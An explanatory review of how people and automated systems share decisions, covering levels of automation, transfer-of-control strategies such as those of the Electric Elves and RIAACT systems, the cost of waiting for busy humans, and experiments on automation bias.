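# Speed and human control in decisions shared between people and automated systems

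## What do speed, accuracy and autonomy mean when people and machines share decisions?

People and automated systems share a decision when both have a part in choosing what to do. Pilots share decisions with flight-management computers, air traffic controllers with conflict-detection software and, more recently, programmers with AI agents that write and run code. Engineers and psychologists have studied such arrangements since at least the 1970s, mostly in work where a late or wrong decision can do harm. Much of the design problem is deciding how far the machine may go before a person has agreed, which affects how long a decision takes and how often it is right.

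A remotely operated truck is carrying medical supplies through a town after an earthquake when rubble blocks its planned road. Its software finds a detour while an operator watches through the truck's cameras. With little autonomy, the software shows the operator the detour, and the truck waits until the operator accepts it or draws another. With more autonomy, the software announces the detour and takes it after ten seconds unless the operator objects. With full autonomy, the truck turns off at once, and the operator may or may not notice the change on the map. The truck may lose most of a minute in the first case and almost nothing in the last. But the operator may know that the detour crosses a bridge the town closed that morning, and a fully autonomous truck will be on its way there before anyone can object.

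Autonomy here means freedom to decide, which is different from skill. Hussein and Abbass (2018) make this distinction in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*. In their account, a machine with more freedom than its capabilities justify performs badly because people over-rely on it, while some of a machine's capability goes unused if it has less freedom than it could handle.

### Who may start or take over a decision

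A mixed-initiative system is one in which either the person or the machine can start, take over or hand back a decision. The term dates from 1970, when Carbonell applied it to a teaching program that held a dialogue with students, as Jiang and Arkin recount in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* (2015). A looser definition, in the 1999 essay collection *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, requires only that each party contribute what it does best at the right moment. Jiang and Arkin use a stricter one, in which an initiative, which can be anything from steering to setting a mission's goal, is mixed only when each side has the authority to seize it from the other. They criticise many supposedly mixed-initiative robots because only the human has that authority. A truck that takes over the steering when its operator heads towards a hole, and gives it back afterwards, meets their definition,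 but one that only waits for approval does not. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analysed 86 papers related to data-analysis tools and found no consensus on what the term means.

Adjustable autonomy means that the machine's authority to decide can change while the work goes on. An operator might let a truck choose its own detours on open roads but insist on approving each one near a hospital. A transfer of control passes the authority to make a decision from the machine to a person, or back. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011, first published in 2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe describe whether and when to transfer control as arguably the field's fundamental research problem. Their mathematical model weighs the quality of a decision against costs that include the wait cost, which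 is the loss that builds up until the decision is made.

Adjustable autonomy and mixed initiative overlap but are not the same. If an operator can switch a truck between modes but the truck can never take over by itself, the system has adjustable autonomy but not mixed initiative. Robotics also distinguishes shared control, in which the machine continuously blends its own corrections into the person's joystick movements, from traded control, in which the two take turns. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) traces shared control to work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. Waiting is mainly a problem in traded control, because in shared control neither the person nor the machine has to stop for an answer.

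### Ten levels and four stages

Designers traditionally assigned each task entirely to either a person or a machine, as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) notes. The best-known alternative comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how operators control undersea vehicles remotely. It ranks ten levels of automation by how much of a single function the machine performs.

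In the version of the scale now in general use, the person does everything unaided at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts first and always reports afterwards. At level 8 it reports only if the person asks, and at level 9 it reports only what its program selects. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person.

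The truck that waits for approval is at level 5, and the truck with the ten-second countdown is at level 6. The levels are adjacent, but the operator's silence has opposite effects. If the operator has fallen asleep, the level 5 truck stays where it is, while the level 6 truck drives on.

Many current AI agents also work at level 5, using approval prompts to request a person's permission before taking an action such as deleting a file. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests using the older transfer-of-control rules to decide when such an agent should act, ask for information, seek authorisation or return control. The rules would need additions because an agent's tools can have uncertain results, some of its actions are irreversible and the person may not be available.

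Sheridan and Verplank's scale mostly describes how a machine and a person choose an action. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens pointed out that a machine can also help before and after the choice, and distinguished four stages of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the truck, these stages are scanning the street, working out which roads are passable, picking a detour and driving it. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The truck might scan the street and judge the roads by itself, leave the choice of detour to the operator, and then drive the chosen route without help.

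Researchers combine levels and stages into a degree of automation to compare whole systems. All else being equal, a system ranks higher if it automates the same stage at a higher level, or a later stage at the same level. A later stage counts as more automation partly because systems that automate a late stage usually automate the earlier ones too. A system with both a higher level and a later stage therefore ranks above one with a lower level and an earlier stage.

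The rules cannot rank every pair of systems. Suppose one truck fully automates the analysis of the roads but gives no help with choosing a route, while another helps only slightly with the analysis but also suggests a detour. The first has the higher level and the second reaches the later stage. To rank them, someone would have to decide how much help with choosing is worth a given amount of help with analysis, and there is no common unit for comparing the two. For the same reason, the degree of automation is an ordinal ranking and not a measurement. Rank 3 is more automated than rank 2, but nobody can say that the step between them equals the step from 1 to 2, or that rank 4 is twice as automated as rank 2. An experimenter can test whether decisions get faster as the rank rises, but cannot calculate the seconds saved per unit of automation. Rank 2 in one laboratory may also be a very different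 machine from rank 2 in another.

A more basic doubt is whether these schemes describe what operators do in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher Kaber, agree with him that models built on stages of human information processing may not. The levels are still widely used. Monadjemi and colleagues, for example, sorted their data-analysis tools by a ten-step scale. The levels work well as a vocabulary but are much less secure as a theory of behaviour.

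### Where the time goes

Response time runs from the moment the situation calls for a decision to the moment the person or the machine makes it, including any wait for a person. It has five parts:

response time = computation + notification + return of attention + judgement + execution

Computation is the time the machine needs to produce its options or recommendation. Notification is the time the message takes to reach the person. Return of attention is the time the person needs to leave their other work, find the right screen and grasp what is going on. Judgement is the time they spend weighing the choice. Execution here is only the time it takes to give the command that commits the truck to a route, not the drive.

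Hussein and Abbass cite evidence that people can take a long time to recover from an interruption and regain their grasp of the main task, and that constantly switching between tasks makes them markedly slower and more prone to error. An operator may also have other requests waiting. Their review describes a model by Donmez and colleagues that treats a person supervising several unmanned vehicles as a single server working through a queue, where the vehicles' autonomy determines how fast new tasks arrive. When the machine takes over a decision in a queue, it also shortens the wait for the decisions behind it.

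With round numbers chosen purely for illustration, the truck's response time in seconds might look like this:

| Level | Computation | Notification | Return of attention | Judgement | Execution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3: offers options | 2 | 1 | 15 | 35 | 5 | 58 |
| 4: recommends one | 2 | 1 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 43 |
| 5: acts on approval | 2 | 1 | 15 | 20 | 1 | 39 |
| 6: acts unless vetoed | 2 | 1 | 10 for attention and judgement together | – | 1 | 14 |
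| 7–10: acts first | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

An operator decides faster when given one recommendation instead of a list of options, because there is only one route to check. Letting the machine act once the operator approves saves only the time spent on keystrokes. The large time savings come at level 6, where a fixed countdown replaces two delays of unpredictable length, and at level 7, where any report comes after the decision and so doesn't delay it.

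This operator needs 35 seconds to look up and reach a judgement, so a ten-second countdown to veto the action gives them control in name only. An operator who was already watching the screen might have time to object. Whether level 6 gives a person real control depends on whether the countdown is long enough for them to judge and respond, and the level number doesn't specify the length of the countdown or the time they need.

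### Two trade-offs that are easy to confuse

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. It counts every error equally, even though a detour that wastes five minutes is less harmful than one that ends on a collapsed bridge. When errors differ greatly in severity, the better measure is the expected value of the decision, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

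People can usually trade accuracy for speed without a machine, because someone who answers sooner has gathered less evidence. Suppose the operator is comparing camera images of two detours, and each look takes two seconds and points to the better one 70 per cent of the time. Going by the majority of three independent looks takes six seconds and raises accuracy to 78 per cent. Five looks raise it to 84 per cent after ten seconds, and nine looks to 90 per cent after eighteen. Psychologists describe people as setting a threshold, the amount of evidence they require before committing, which time pressure lowers. The first four extra looks add about 14 percentage points and the next four about 6, and further looking adds nothing once the images have nothing new to show.

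This human speed-accuracy trade-off applies to only one part of the response time, the judgement. The trade-off between machine autonomy and human control concerns whose judgement decides the outcome and whether action waits for that judgement. Confusing the two leads to the mistaken belief that every second saved must reduce accuracy. The fifteen seconds the operator spends finishing a radio call and turning back to the screen do not improve the decision, so a better alarm that cut them to five would speed up the decision without making it worse.

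Nor does accuracy have to fall when the machine stops asking. Let r be the machine's reliability, the share of cases in which its own output is correct. Let c be the share of its wrong proposals that the person catches and puts right, and f the share of its correct proposals that the person wrongly replaces. With approval, the two together are right in this share of cases:

accuracy with approval = r(1 − f) + (1 − r)c

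Without approval, accuracy is r. Asking the person therefore improves accuracy only when (1 − r)c is greater than rf, that is, when the person corrects more wrong decisions than they reject right ones. Suppose an operator catches 60 per cent of bad detours and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good ones. If the software is right 80 per cent of the time, requiring the operator's approval raises accuracy to 88 per cent. If the software is right 95 per cent of the time, the same requirement lowers accuracy to about 93 per cent and also delays the truck.

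Both c and f depend on what the person does with the time. An operator who rushes each approval will catch fewer errors. If the truck handles plain detours alone, the operator may have time to study the doubtful ones, and overall accuracy can rise along with autonomy. But the operator may instead spend that time on something else and know less about the truck when a doubtful case arrives.

Human-factors researchers have names for the conditions that determine which of these happens. Workload is how much attention, memory and effort the work demands of a person; Hussein and Abbass report that performance suffers when it is very low or very high. Situation awareness, in the standard account by the psychologist Mica Endsley, involves noticing the relevant facts of a task, understanding what they mean together and predicting what will happen in the near future. Automation bias is following a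 machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not report it. The operator shows this bias by approving the route over the closed bridge, or by overlooking a crack in the road that set off no alarm.

Because machines fail, an arrangement needs two assessments. Routine performance is how well the person and machine do together while the automation works properly. Return-to-manual performance is how well the person does the task by hand after the automation stops, which in this case means steering the truck out of the rubble without the planner. An arrangement can do well on one and badly on the other, and an experiment in which the automation never fails measures only routine performance.

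## When should a system wait for a person, and when should it decide alone?

In 2000 a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute handed part of its office routine to software assistants called the Electric Elves. Each member had an assistant named Friday, which tracked its user's location, rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and put its user forward as a speaker. Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. It could ask the user, who normally knew the answer but might not reply for an hour while colleagues waited in the meeting room. Otherwise it had to infer the answer from data such as a GPS position.

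The first version of Friday learned fixed rules. It recorded a dozen features of each situation and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the answers, a standard learning program built one set of rules for choosing an action and another for deciding whether to consult the user. When the rules required it to consult the user, Friday waited until the user answered, however long that took. Scerri and colleagues report that other people arrived for meetings and wasted their time waiting for a reply that never came.

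The researchers then added a time-out, so that Friday acted alone if the user had not answered within five minutes. Performance improved, but some dramatic failures occurred once the system ran 24 hours a day. One Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time-out forced it to choose. Another delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each. It applied its rule correctly, but the rule left out the nuisance to everyone else. A third cancelled a meeting with the division director after over-generalising from its training examples.

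Each of these failures involved overlooking a different harm. Waiting indefinitely didn't account for the harm of delay, and the time-out didn't account for how much harm a wrong decision could do. The endless postponements didn't account for the disruption of repeatedly changing other people's plans.

### Four quantities and a sequence of moves

The model that Scerri and colleagues published in 2002 measures these losses on one scale, using four quantities. The first is the expected value of the decision each possible decider would make. The second is the probability that the person will have replied by any given moment. The third is the harm caused by waiting (the "wait cost"), which never falls as time passes and stops growing at a deadline, after which further delay does no more damage. The fourth is the harm caused by changing the plan to allow more time, for example by moving the meeting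 back 15 minutes.

A transfer-of-control strategy is a sequence of moves that the system plans in advance and follows until someone makes the decision. Scerri and colleagues write each strategy as a string of letters:

- A: the agent, meaning the software, decides at once.
- H: the agent asks the human and waits for as long as it takes.
- HA: the agent asks the human, then takes back control and decides if no answer has come.
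- HDA: the agent asks, delays the joint activity to gain time, and finally decides if there is still no answer.

Friday's five-minute time-out was H(5)A in this notation. Earlier work had mostly compared only A with H. LookOut, a calendar assistant that the computer scientist Eric Horvitz described in 1999, chose whether to act, do nothing or open a dialogue, based mainly on how likely the user was to want the action. It had no provision for a user who did not answer in time.

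The expected utility (EU) of a strategy is the average quality of the decision it leads to, minus the average cost of the time it takes. Let QA(t) and QH(t) be the quality of the agent's and the human's decision at time t, W(t) the wait cost and p(t) the probability density of the human's reply, which is how likely a reply is around each moment. If the agent can decide instantly, then

EU(A) = QA(0) − W(0)

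EU(H) = ∫₀^∞ p(t) [QH(t) − W(t)] dt

EU(HA) = ∫₀^T p(t) [QH(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) [QA(T) − W(T)]

Here T is the time at which the agent takes back control, and S(T) is the probability that no reply has come by then. The integral in the last equation covers the cases where the human answers in time. The other term covers the cases where the agent has to decide after all and has already incurred the loss from waiting.

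### The moment to take control back

The best value of T has a simple form if the two qualities are constant and the human is equally likely to answer in any minute that remains. Let r be the response rate (not reliability, as in the approval formula), so that the average response time is 1/r. Suppose Friday has already waited T minutes and could wait a moment longer. The chance of a reply in each further minute is about r, and a reply improves the decision by QH − QA. The extra minute also adds W′(T), the rate at which the wait cost is rising. Friday should therefore keep waiting as long as

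r(QH − QA) > W′(T)

The calculus gives the same answer. The derivative of EU(HA) with respect to T is e^(−rT) [r(QH − QA) − W′(T)]. The factor e^(−rT) is the probability that the human has not yet answered, which is always positive, so only the bracket determines whether more waiting helps. If W′ keeps rising, the bracket turns negative once and stays negative, and the best time to take back control is when it equals zero. The loss from waiting so far does not appear in the rule, because Friday cannot recover it whether it waits or acts.

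Suppose a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the user is right 90 per cent of the time and Friday 70 per cent. Let the loss from keeping colleagues waiting, W(t), be 0.005t², with t in minutes. The loss is then 0.02 after two minutes and 0.5 after ten, and W′(T) is 0.01T. If the user takes ten minutes to respond on average, r is 0.1 and r(QH − QA) is 0.02. W′(T) reaches that value after two minutes, so Friday should take back control then. If the average response takes two minutes, r is 0.5 and Friday should wait ten minutes.

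| Average response time | Decide at once (A) | Wait without limit (H) | Best time to take back control | Ask, then take back (HA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.70 | 0.86 | 10 minutes | 0.86 |
| 10 minutes | 0.70 | −0.10 | 2 minutes | 0.72 |
| 100 minutes | 0.70 | −99.10 | 12 seconds | 0.70 |

Friday should wait longer for the faster user because each minute of waiting is five times as likely to bring an answer as a minute spent waiting for the ten-minute user. The take-back time hardly matters with the faster user, because fewer than one request in a hundred is still unanswered after ten minutes. With the ten-minute user, the take-back time prevents a disaster, but Friday takes over about 82 per cent of requests before getting an answer, and asking gains an average of only 0.02 over deciding at once. If interrupting the user does more harm than that, Friday shouldn't ask.

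If the wait cost instead rises by a constant amount each minute, W′ is a fixed number and the comparison comes out the same way at every moment. The best choice is then either to ask and wait indefinitely or not to ask at all. With the ten-minute user, the break-even cost is 0.02 a minute. At 0.01 a minute, waiting indefinitely is worth 0.80, which beats Friday's 0.70. At 0.03, it is worth only 0.60. No time-out can do better than the better of these two options, because after five minutes of silence Friday faces the same choice as at the start. Scerri and colleagues also derive this result, and point out that it can hold even where the total wait cost may become high.

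A deadline complicates the rule. If further delay does no more harm once the deadline has passed, a system that has missed it might as well wait for the better answer. Just before the deadline, the system has to compare acting now with waiting until well after the deadline, not just with waiting another minute.

### Buying time, and why no strategy always wins

Changing the plan reduces the harm from waiting. Suppose Friday asks the ten-minute user and simultaneously postpones the meeting by ten minutes. Nobody is kept waiting during those ten minutes, and Friday takes back control two minutes after they end. Expected utility rises from 0.72 to 0.83, before subtracting the harm from the postponement itself, so postponing is worthwhile if that harm is below about 0.11. The same postponement adds only 0.04 for the two-minute user, who would probably have answered soon anyway, and 0.02 for someone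 who takes 100 minutes, who probably won't answer even with the extra time. Assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, Scerri and colleagues also found that extra time is most useful when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high.

Their estimates for the Electric Elves show how much the best strategy depends on the circumstances. Users took an average of five minutes to answer a question on their workstation, an hour on a handheld device, and about two days to say whether they would give a research presentation. For a small meeting with the user as an active participant who was in the office, the expected utilities, in arbitrary units, were 14.8 for deciding alone, −277 for waiting indefinitely and 41.9 for asking and then taking back control. Adding a postponement raised the last figure slightly, to 42.05. If the same user was away from the department, the postponement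 lowered it from 31.4 to 28.0. For a large meeting where an absent user would only be listening, asking first and deciding alone both had an expected utility of 14.6, and adding a postponement to asking first reduced it to 7.7.

These calculations also show why the time-out was unreliable. H(5)A does well when Friday's decision would be about as good as the user's, but badly when the user's would be ten times better. Scerri and colleagues proved that no strategy is best in every domain, and that any number of postponements is optimal for some combination of penalties and response times. They also calculated the best strategy for randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 possible deciders, and in 70 per cent of cases it had more than one move. When the penalty for waiting rose very slowly, it was usually best to hand the decision to the best decider permanently. When it rose fast, most of the best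 strategies gave that decider a brief chance and then took back control. Longer sequences were useful mainly when the penalty rose at a rate between these extremes.

Scerri and colleagues found that Friday acted most autonomously when the penalty for changing a plan was very low or very high. They varied this penalty and counted how many of the planner's 2,800 possible situations for each meeting led it to consult the user. If postponing a meeting does little harm, Friday can postpone it without asking. If postponing is extremely harmful, Friday can rule it out. The right choice is least clear at intermediate penalties, so the user's knowledge is most useful there. The count peaked in the same way when they varied the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting. At the high end of that range, however, Friday stopped asking because it could not risk a slow reply, even though its own decision might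 be poor.

For everyday use, the group replaced the learned rules with a Markov decision process, a method for planning a series of actions whose outcomes are uncertain. It combined the four quantities with a penalty for each kind of interruption, and effectively prevented Friday from postponing the same meeting four times. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. About half of most users' meetings were delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays without being told to. None of the catastrophic mistakes recurred. When Friday still made errors, it typically consulted the user a few minutes too early.

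The evidence from this trial is encouraging but limited, because the researchers tested the system on their own group and had no comparison group. Users also adapted to the software, which was called Friday. Some made sure to arrive a minute or two early in case it treated them as late and delayed the meeting.

The planner was also unnecessary for deciding when to close the auction that chose a speaker for the research meeting. The costs and the pattern of bids varied little between auctions, so the best strategy also varied little. The researchers replaced the planner with three lines of code for HA, and in a replay of three past auctions the new code closed them within a few hours of the original times. A fixed rule can therefore be good enough if response times and costs are stable.

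### When the person may be wrong and time is short

Friday's planner assumed that any answer from the user was correct. This was reasonable for questions about the user's own plans, but it is much less so when a person is directing a team of machines and cannot see what each one sees. *The Future of Disaster Response* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005) describes trials of DEFACTO, a system in which a human commander and software agents sent fire engines to fires in a simulated city. The fires spread to neighbouring buildings if nobody contained them quickly.

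Three volunteers each completed 27 runs of 15 minutes, with 4, 6 or 10 engines. In some runs the commander allocated all the engines. In others the agents tried first, individually or as a team, and passed on only the tasks they couldn't handle. The researchers compared the number of buildings saved with the number the agents saved alone. With four engines, the strategies involving the commander saved more. With ten, the agents alone saved more than any of those strategies did for two of the three volunteers. When the agents tried first, going from four engines to six reduced the number of buildings saved for two volunteers, whereas agents working alone saved more as engines were added.

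These results contradicted a 2003 study by an overlapping group, which had concluded that human involvement always helped. Schurr and colleagues attribute the general pattern to two limits on the commander. People decide more slowly than software, so fires burn unattended while they think, and they can direct only so many engines at once. Better decisions for each engine can't make up for this if most engines are waiting for orders. The researchers couldn't explain the drop at six engines. With three volunteers and three runs per condition, some of it may be due to chance. The trials show that human input can make a team perform worse, but not how often or at what team size.

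The same line of work led to *RIAACT* (Resolving Inconsistencies in Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time). Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) start from the finding that a team should neither accept nor reject human input blindly, so their model separates decisions on which the human and the agents agree from those on which they disagree. Whoever has control can decide or transfer control to the other side. If the two sides disagree about a decision, the team can carry it out anyway or first try to resolve the disagreement. Resolving it should lead to a better decision but takes an uncertain amount of time, and anything the team finishes after the deadline is worth nothing.

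Earlier planners, including Friday's, divided time into steps. Long steps can make the planner miss the moment when it should act, while short ones greatly increase the number of situations it has to consider. Friday needed 2,800 for a single meeting because its time steps were short. RIAACT treats time as continuous. For each state of a decision, such as "the human has control" or "the agents disagree with the human", it calculates the expected utility of every available action as a curve over the time remaining. The team then takes the action with the highest expected utility at that moment.

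In a test with six agents, the simulated human took about three seconds to decide and the agents half a second. Resolving a disagreement took nine seconds on average, with a standard deviation of five. The calculated policy left a decision with the human if more than 3.6 seconds remained before the deadline. Otherwise, it transferred the decision to the agents, which would decide less well but in time. If the agents had decided and the human disagreed, the policy was to try to resolve it only if at least 14.8 seconds remained.

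That threshold is well above the nine-second average because in this version the team had to finish any action it started. If a discussion overran, the team would miss the deadline and be unable to carry out even the mediocre decision it already had. In 2009 the same three researchers extended RIAACT with interruptible actions, which the team can stop at any point. Starting a discussion is then less risky, because the team can end it just before the deadline and carry out the existing decision.

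The 2008 version also ran in the DEFACTO simulation, again with a simulated human. The human had made a decision, the agents disagreed, and 8.7 seconds remained before the fires spread out of control. The researchers assumed that half of such disagreements were useful. Over 50 runs for each setting, RIAACT saved more buildings on average than either always accepting the human's decision or always rejecting it. Its advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve. The advantage was smallest, though still statistically significant, when resolving them took 12 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 2, which leaves only about a 5 per cent chance of finishing in time. The two alternatives were crude, and a program that resolves disagreements in times drawn from a fixed distribution is a poor stand-in for a commander under stress. The experiment shows that the option to resolve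 a disagreement is useful when its duration is known, but it does not show that real teams can predict that duration.

### Wrong estimates and silent users

All these strategies depend on estimates, and some errors are worse than others. Suppose Friday's estimate of the average response time for the user in the earlier example is two minutes, when the true figure is ten. Friday will wait up to ten minutes, and the expected utility will fall to 0.56, compared with 0.70 for deciding at once. If Friday instead overestimates the response time and gives up after two minutes on a user who answers in two minutes on average, the expected utility is 0.82 instead of 0.86. When the wait cost accelerates, it is therefore safer to overestimate response times than to underestimate them.

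Decision quality is harder to measure than response time, because a system may never find out whether its own choice would have been better than the person's. The difference in quality between their choices also varies from case to case, particularly between easy and difficult decisions, so an average can be misleading. Some systems try to learn how competent they are while operating.

The assumption that a reply is equally likely at every moment is convenient but often wrong. Scerri and colleagues call it a reasonable approximation for people moving around during the day. But if the chance of a reply falls as the silence goes on, a time-out can make sense even with a constant wait cost. Suppose a user is equally likely to be at their desk, where they answer in two minutes on average, or out of the building, where they take an hour. After ten minutes without a reply, there is less than a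 1 per cent chance that they are at the desk, so a quick answer is very unlikely. At a constant wait cost of 0.02 a minute, Friday should have taken back control after a little over three minutes.

### When everyone is asking the same person

The 2002 model deals with one decision at a time, but Scerri and colleagues acknowledged that passing many decisions to the same user makes a prompt reply to any of them less likely. This problem has become a central concern in recent work on AI systems. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) sets out the common rule that a system should consult an expert whenever doing so is expected to reduce its loss by more than a penalty for asking. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) criticises the usual assumption that this penalty is constant. The real penalty is delay, which depends on how busy the person is and rises faster than the number of requests.

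Suppose requests arrive at random and one person handles them in turn, taking two minutes each on average. The average response time is about two minutes when requests are rare, 4 minutes at 15 requests an hour, 10 at 24, and 20 at 27. Going from a few requests an hour to 24 therefore raises the response time from that of the two-minute user in the earlier example to that of the ten-minute user, and cuts the value of asking from 0.86 to 0.72. At 24 an hour, one more request adds about 50 minutes of waiting in total, 10 for itself and 40 for those behind it, so a system that counts only its own wait will ask too often.

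*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) gives a rule for a language model that can either answer a query itself or defer it to human experts with a limited queue. The model should defer if its chance of being right is below 1 − M/c, where c is the cost of an error and M is the full cost of deferring, including the extra congestion it is likely to cause later. Suppose an error costs 100. If M is 5 because the experts are idle, the model should defer any answer that is less than 95 per cent likely to be right. If a backlog raises M to 30, the threshold drops to 70 per cent, and when the queue is full the model has to answer everything itself. The rule minimises the total cost, but it also means that the model handles its most doubtful cases alone when the experts are busiest.

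Congestion may also affect the quality of the human's decision, which the 2002 calculations held constant. In the *Queue & AI* (2026) model, reviewers check AI outputs more selectively as their queue grows, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. This is a sensible use of their time, but they will miss some errors they would have caught when the queue was shorter. An arrangement that assumes the 90 per cent accuracy of an unhurried person could therefore produce slower and less accurate answers under heavy use.

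One remedy is to reduce the loss from waiting. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), several AI agents share one person, who is available only some of the time. After asking a question, an agent can work on any part of its task that doesn't depend on the answer, such as collecting suppliers' prices while it waits to hear which requirement applies. It can also keep searching existing records, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer there. In the take-back rule, W′ stays close to zero until the agent runs out of other work, so the agent loses little by asking early and waiting.

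Some new systems don't weigh these factors. The agent in *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) asks for help once it has failed at part of a task more than three times in a row. Its developers chose that limit because it balanced success on complex tasks against unnecessary interruptions in experiments. Repeated failure is a reasonable sign that the agent is stuck, but it doesn't indicate whether anyone is free to help or how much harm the delay will do. A limit that works well with an attentive expert could make the agent wait too long or ask too often when the expert is busy.

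Users do not always want to let a system take back control and make the decision if they stay silent. Some users of the Electric Elves forbade the Friday agent to move meetings to lunchtime, or required it to ask them if they were in their office when a meeting was due to start. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* likewise argues that users of AI agents should be able to restrict an agent's choices without specifying every action, and that those limits should still apply as the agent gains autonomy.

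An agent that must wait for an answer before acting can at least avoid wasting money while it waits. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system for long scientific projects that never approves a permission request or a high-risk action by itself, however much autonomy the user has given it. Before waiting indefinitely, it saves the conversation and its work. It can also check whether anyone is there to answer, and it stops spending if nobody is. This suits a research project, which usually loses little except time while it is paused, but it would not have helped Friday's users, whose colleagues were already in the meeting room.

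## Does more automation make decisions faster and more accurate?

Friday's planner and RIAACT were mostly based on the assumption that software decides faster and people decide better. With most decision aids, though, the machine does part of the work and the person then makes the choice. Experimenters can vary how much the machine does, and measure how long people take and how often they are right.

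Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people make simulated targeting decisions with four kinds of automated support. One kind supplied only information, while the other three gave advice, up to naming the best choice. Reliable automation cut decision times. But when the more reliable automation made an error, accuracy fell more if it had given advice than if it had supplied only information. This is likely because people who have only the information still have to compare the options, and may spot the error while doing so.

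*Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012) tested 100 young adults on a version of this task, half from each of two contrasting genetic groups. A map showed three enemy units, a headquarters and nine friendly units, six of them artillery. The volunteers had ten seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and the artillery unit that should engage it, based on the distances between units. The aid recommended a pair, and volunteers could click a button to see the distances behind its recommendation.

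Each volunteer completed 50 trials without an aid, 50 with an aid that was always right, and 200 with one that was right 80 per cent of the time. Volunteers decided faster with either aid than without one. With the imperfect aid, they took longer when the advice was wrong than when it was right. The accuracy figures below are averages across the two genetic groups.

| Condition | Aid alone, per cent correct | Person, per cent correct |
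|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | 83 |
| Aid always right | 100 | 94 |
| Aid right 80 per cent of the time | 80 | 89 |
| The same aid, trials with right advice | 100 | 91 |
| The same aid, trials with wrong advice | 0 | 81 |

People using the imperfect aid did better than either the aid alone or an unaided person. They would have scored 100 per cent with the perfect aid if they had accepted every recommendation, but they scored 6 points lower because of their own judgement or the ten-second limit.

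The approval formula, r(1 − f) + (1 − r)c, accounts for both results. With the imperfect aid, the volunteers' final answer was wrong on about 9 per cent of trials where the advice was right (f), and right on 81 per cent of trials where the advice was wrong (c). If those rates stayed the same whatever the aid's accuracy, keeping the person in the decision would improve accuracy only if the aid was right less than about 90 per cent of the time. The rates would probably change, because people adjust to the aid they have. When the aid was always right, the volunteers almost never checked the distances.

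Wrong advice seems to have done little harm, since accuracy on trials with wrong advice was only 2 points below unaided accuracy. But everyone worked in the same order, starting without the aid, so they had more practice by the time they received wrong advice. Unaided accuracy may therefore be too low a baseline, which would hide some of the harm and exaggerate the benefit of the aids. The comparison between right and wrong advice is more reliable because those trials were mixed together.

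Experiments on other tasks show the same pattern. In *Automated Decision Aids* (2023), people looking for aircraft on course to come too close to each other were more accurate than unaided people when the aid was right, but made more errors when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested airline pilots whose simulated aircraft were icing up. One aid identified whether the ice was on the wings or the tailplane, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots did better with either aid than with none when it was right, but worse when it was wrong, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong advice hurt their performance more when the aid also recommended an action.

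### The first wrong diagnosis

In the targeting task, the imperfect aid was wrong 40 times, so people had many chances to learn that it made mistakes. Many real systems fail far less often. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) studied what happens when an aid that has always been right gives its first wrong answer.

In one experiment, 56 engineering students trained to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault set off the alarm, the student had to work out its cause, order the right repair and keep the oxygen level or cabin pressure under control until the repair was finished. One group worked without an aid. A second had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and a third had one that also listed the actions to take. The fourth group's aid did both and carried out the actions once the student approved,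 which puts it at level 5.

The experiment had five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the three aided groups had their aids in the middle three. The aids gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one.

This design tests both automation bias and how well people perform when they return to manual control. A complete breakdown is obvious, but an aid that gives wrong advice still seems to be working, so the person has to notice the error.

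| Support | Average seconds to a correct diagnosis while the aid was right | Students who got the misdiagnosed fault wrong | Control of oxygen by hand, last block compared with first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Longer than with any aid | 1 of 14 | – |
| Diagnosis | 28.3 | 6 of 14 | Better |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 28.5 | 7 of 14 | Better |
| Diagnosis, list and action on approval | 20.9 | 5 of 14 | Slightly worse |

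While the aids were right, the students using them diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with 91 per cent for those working by hand. They were also faster. The most automated aid saved more than seven seconds, even though all three aids gave the same diagnosis at the same moment. The students with that aid accepted the diagnosis sooner and, with the most complicated faults, skipped more of the steps needed to verify it. Part of the time saved therefore came from the students checking less.

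Eighteen of the 42 aided students accepted the wrong diagnosis, although the researchers had warned them to check. With only 14 students per group, the differences between the three aids could easily have been due to chance. In the targeting and icing experiments, by contrast, advice on what to do was more harmful than information. One explanation is that all three of Manzey's aids named a specific fault, so even the least automated one gave the students an answer to accept.

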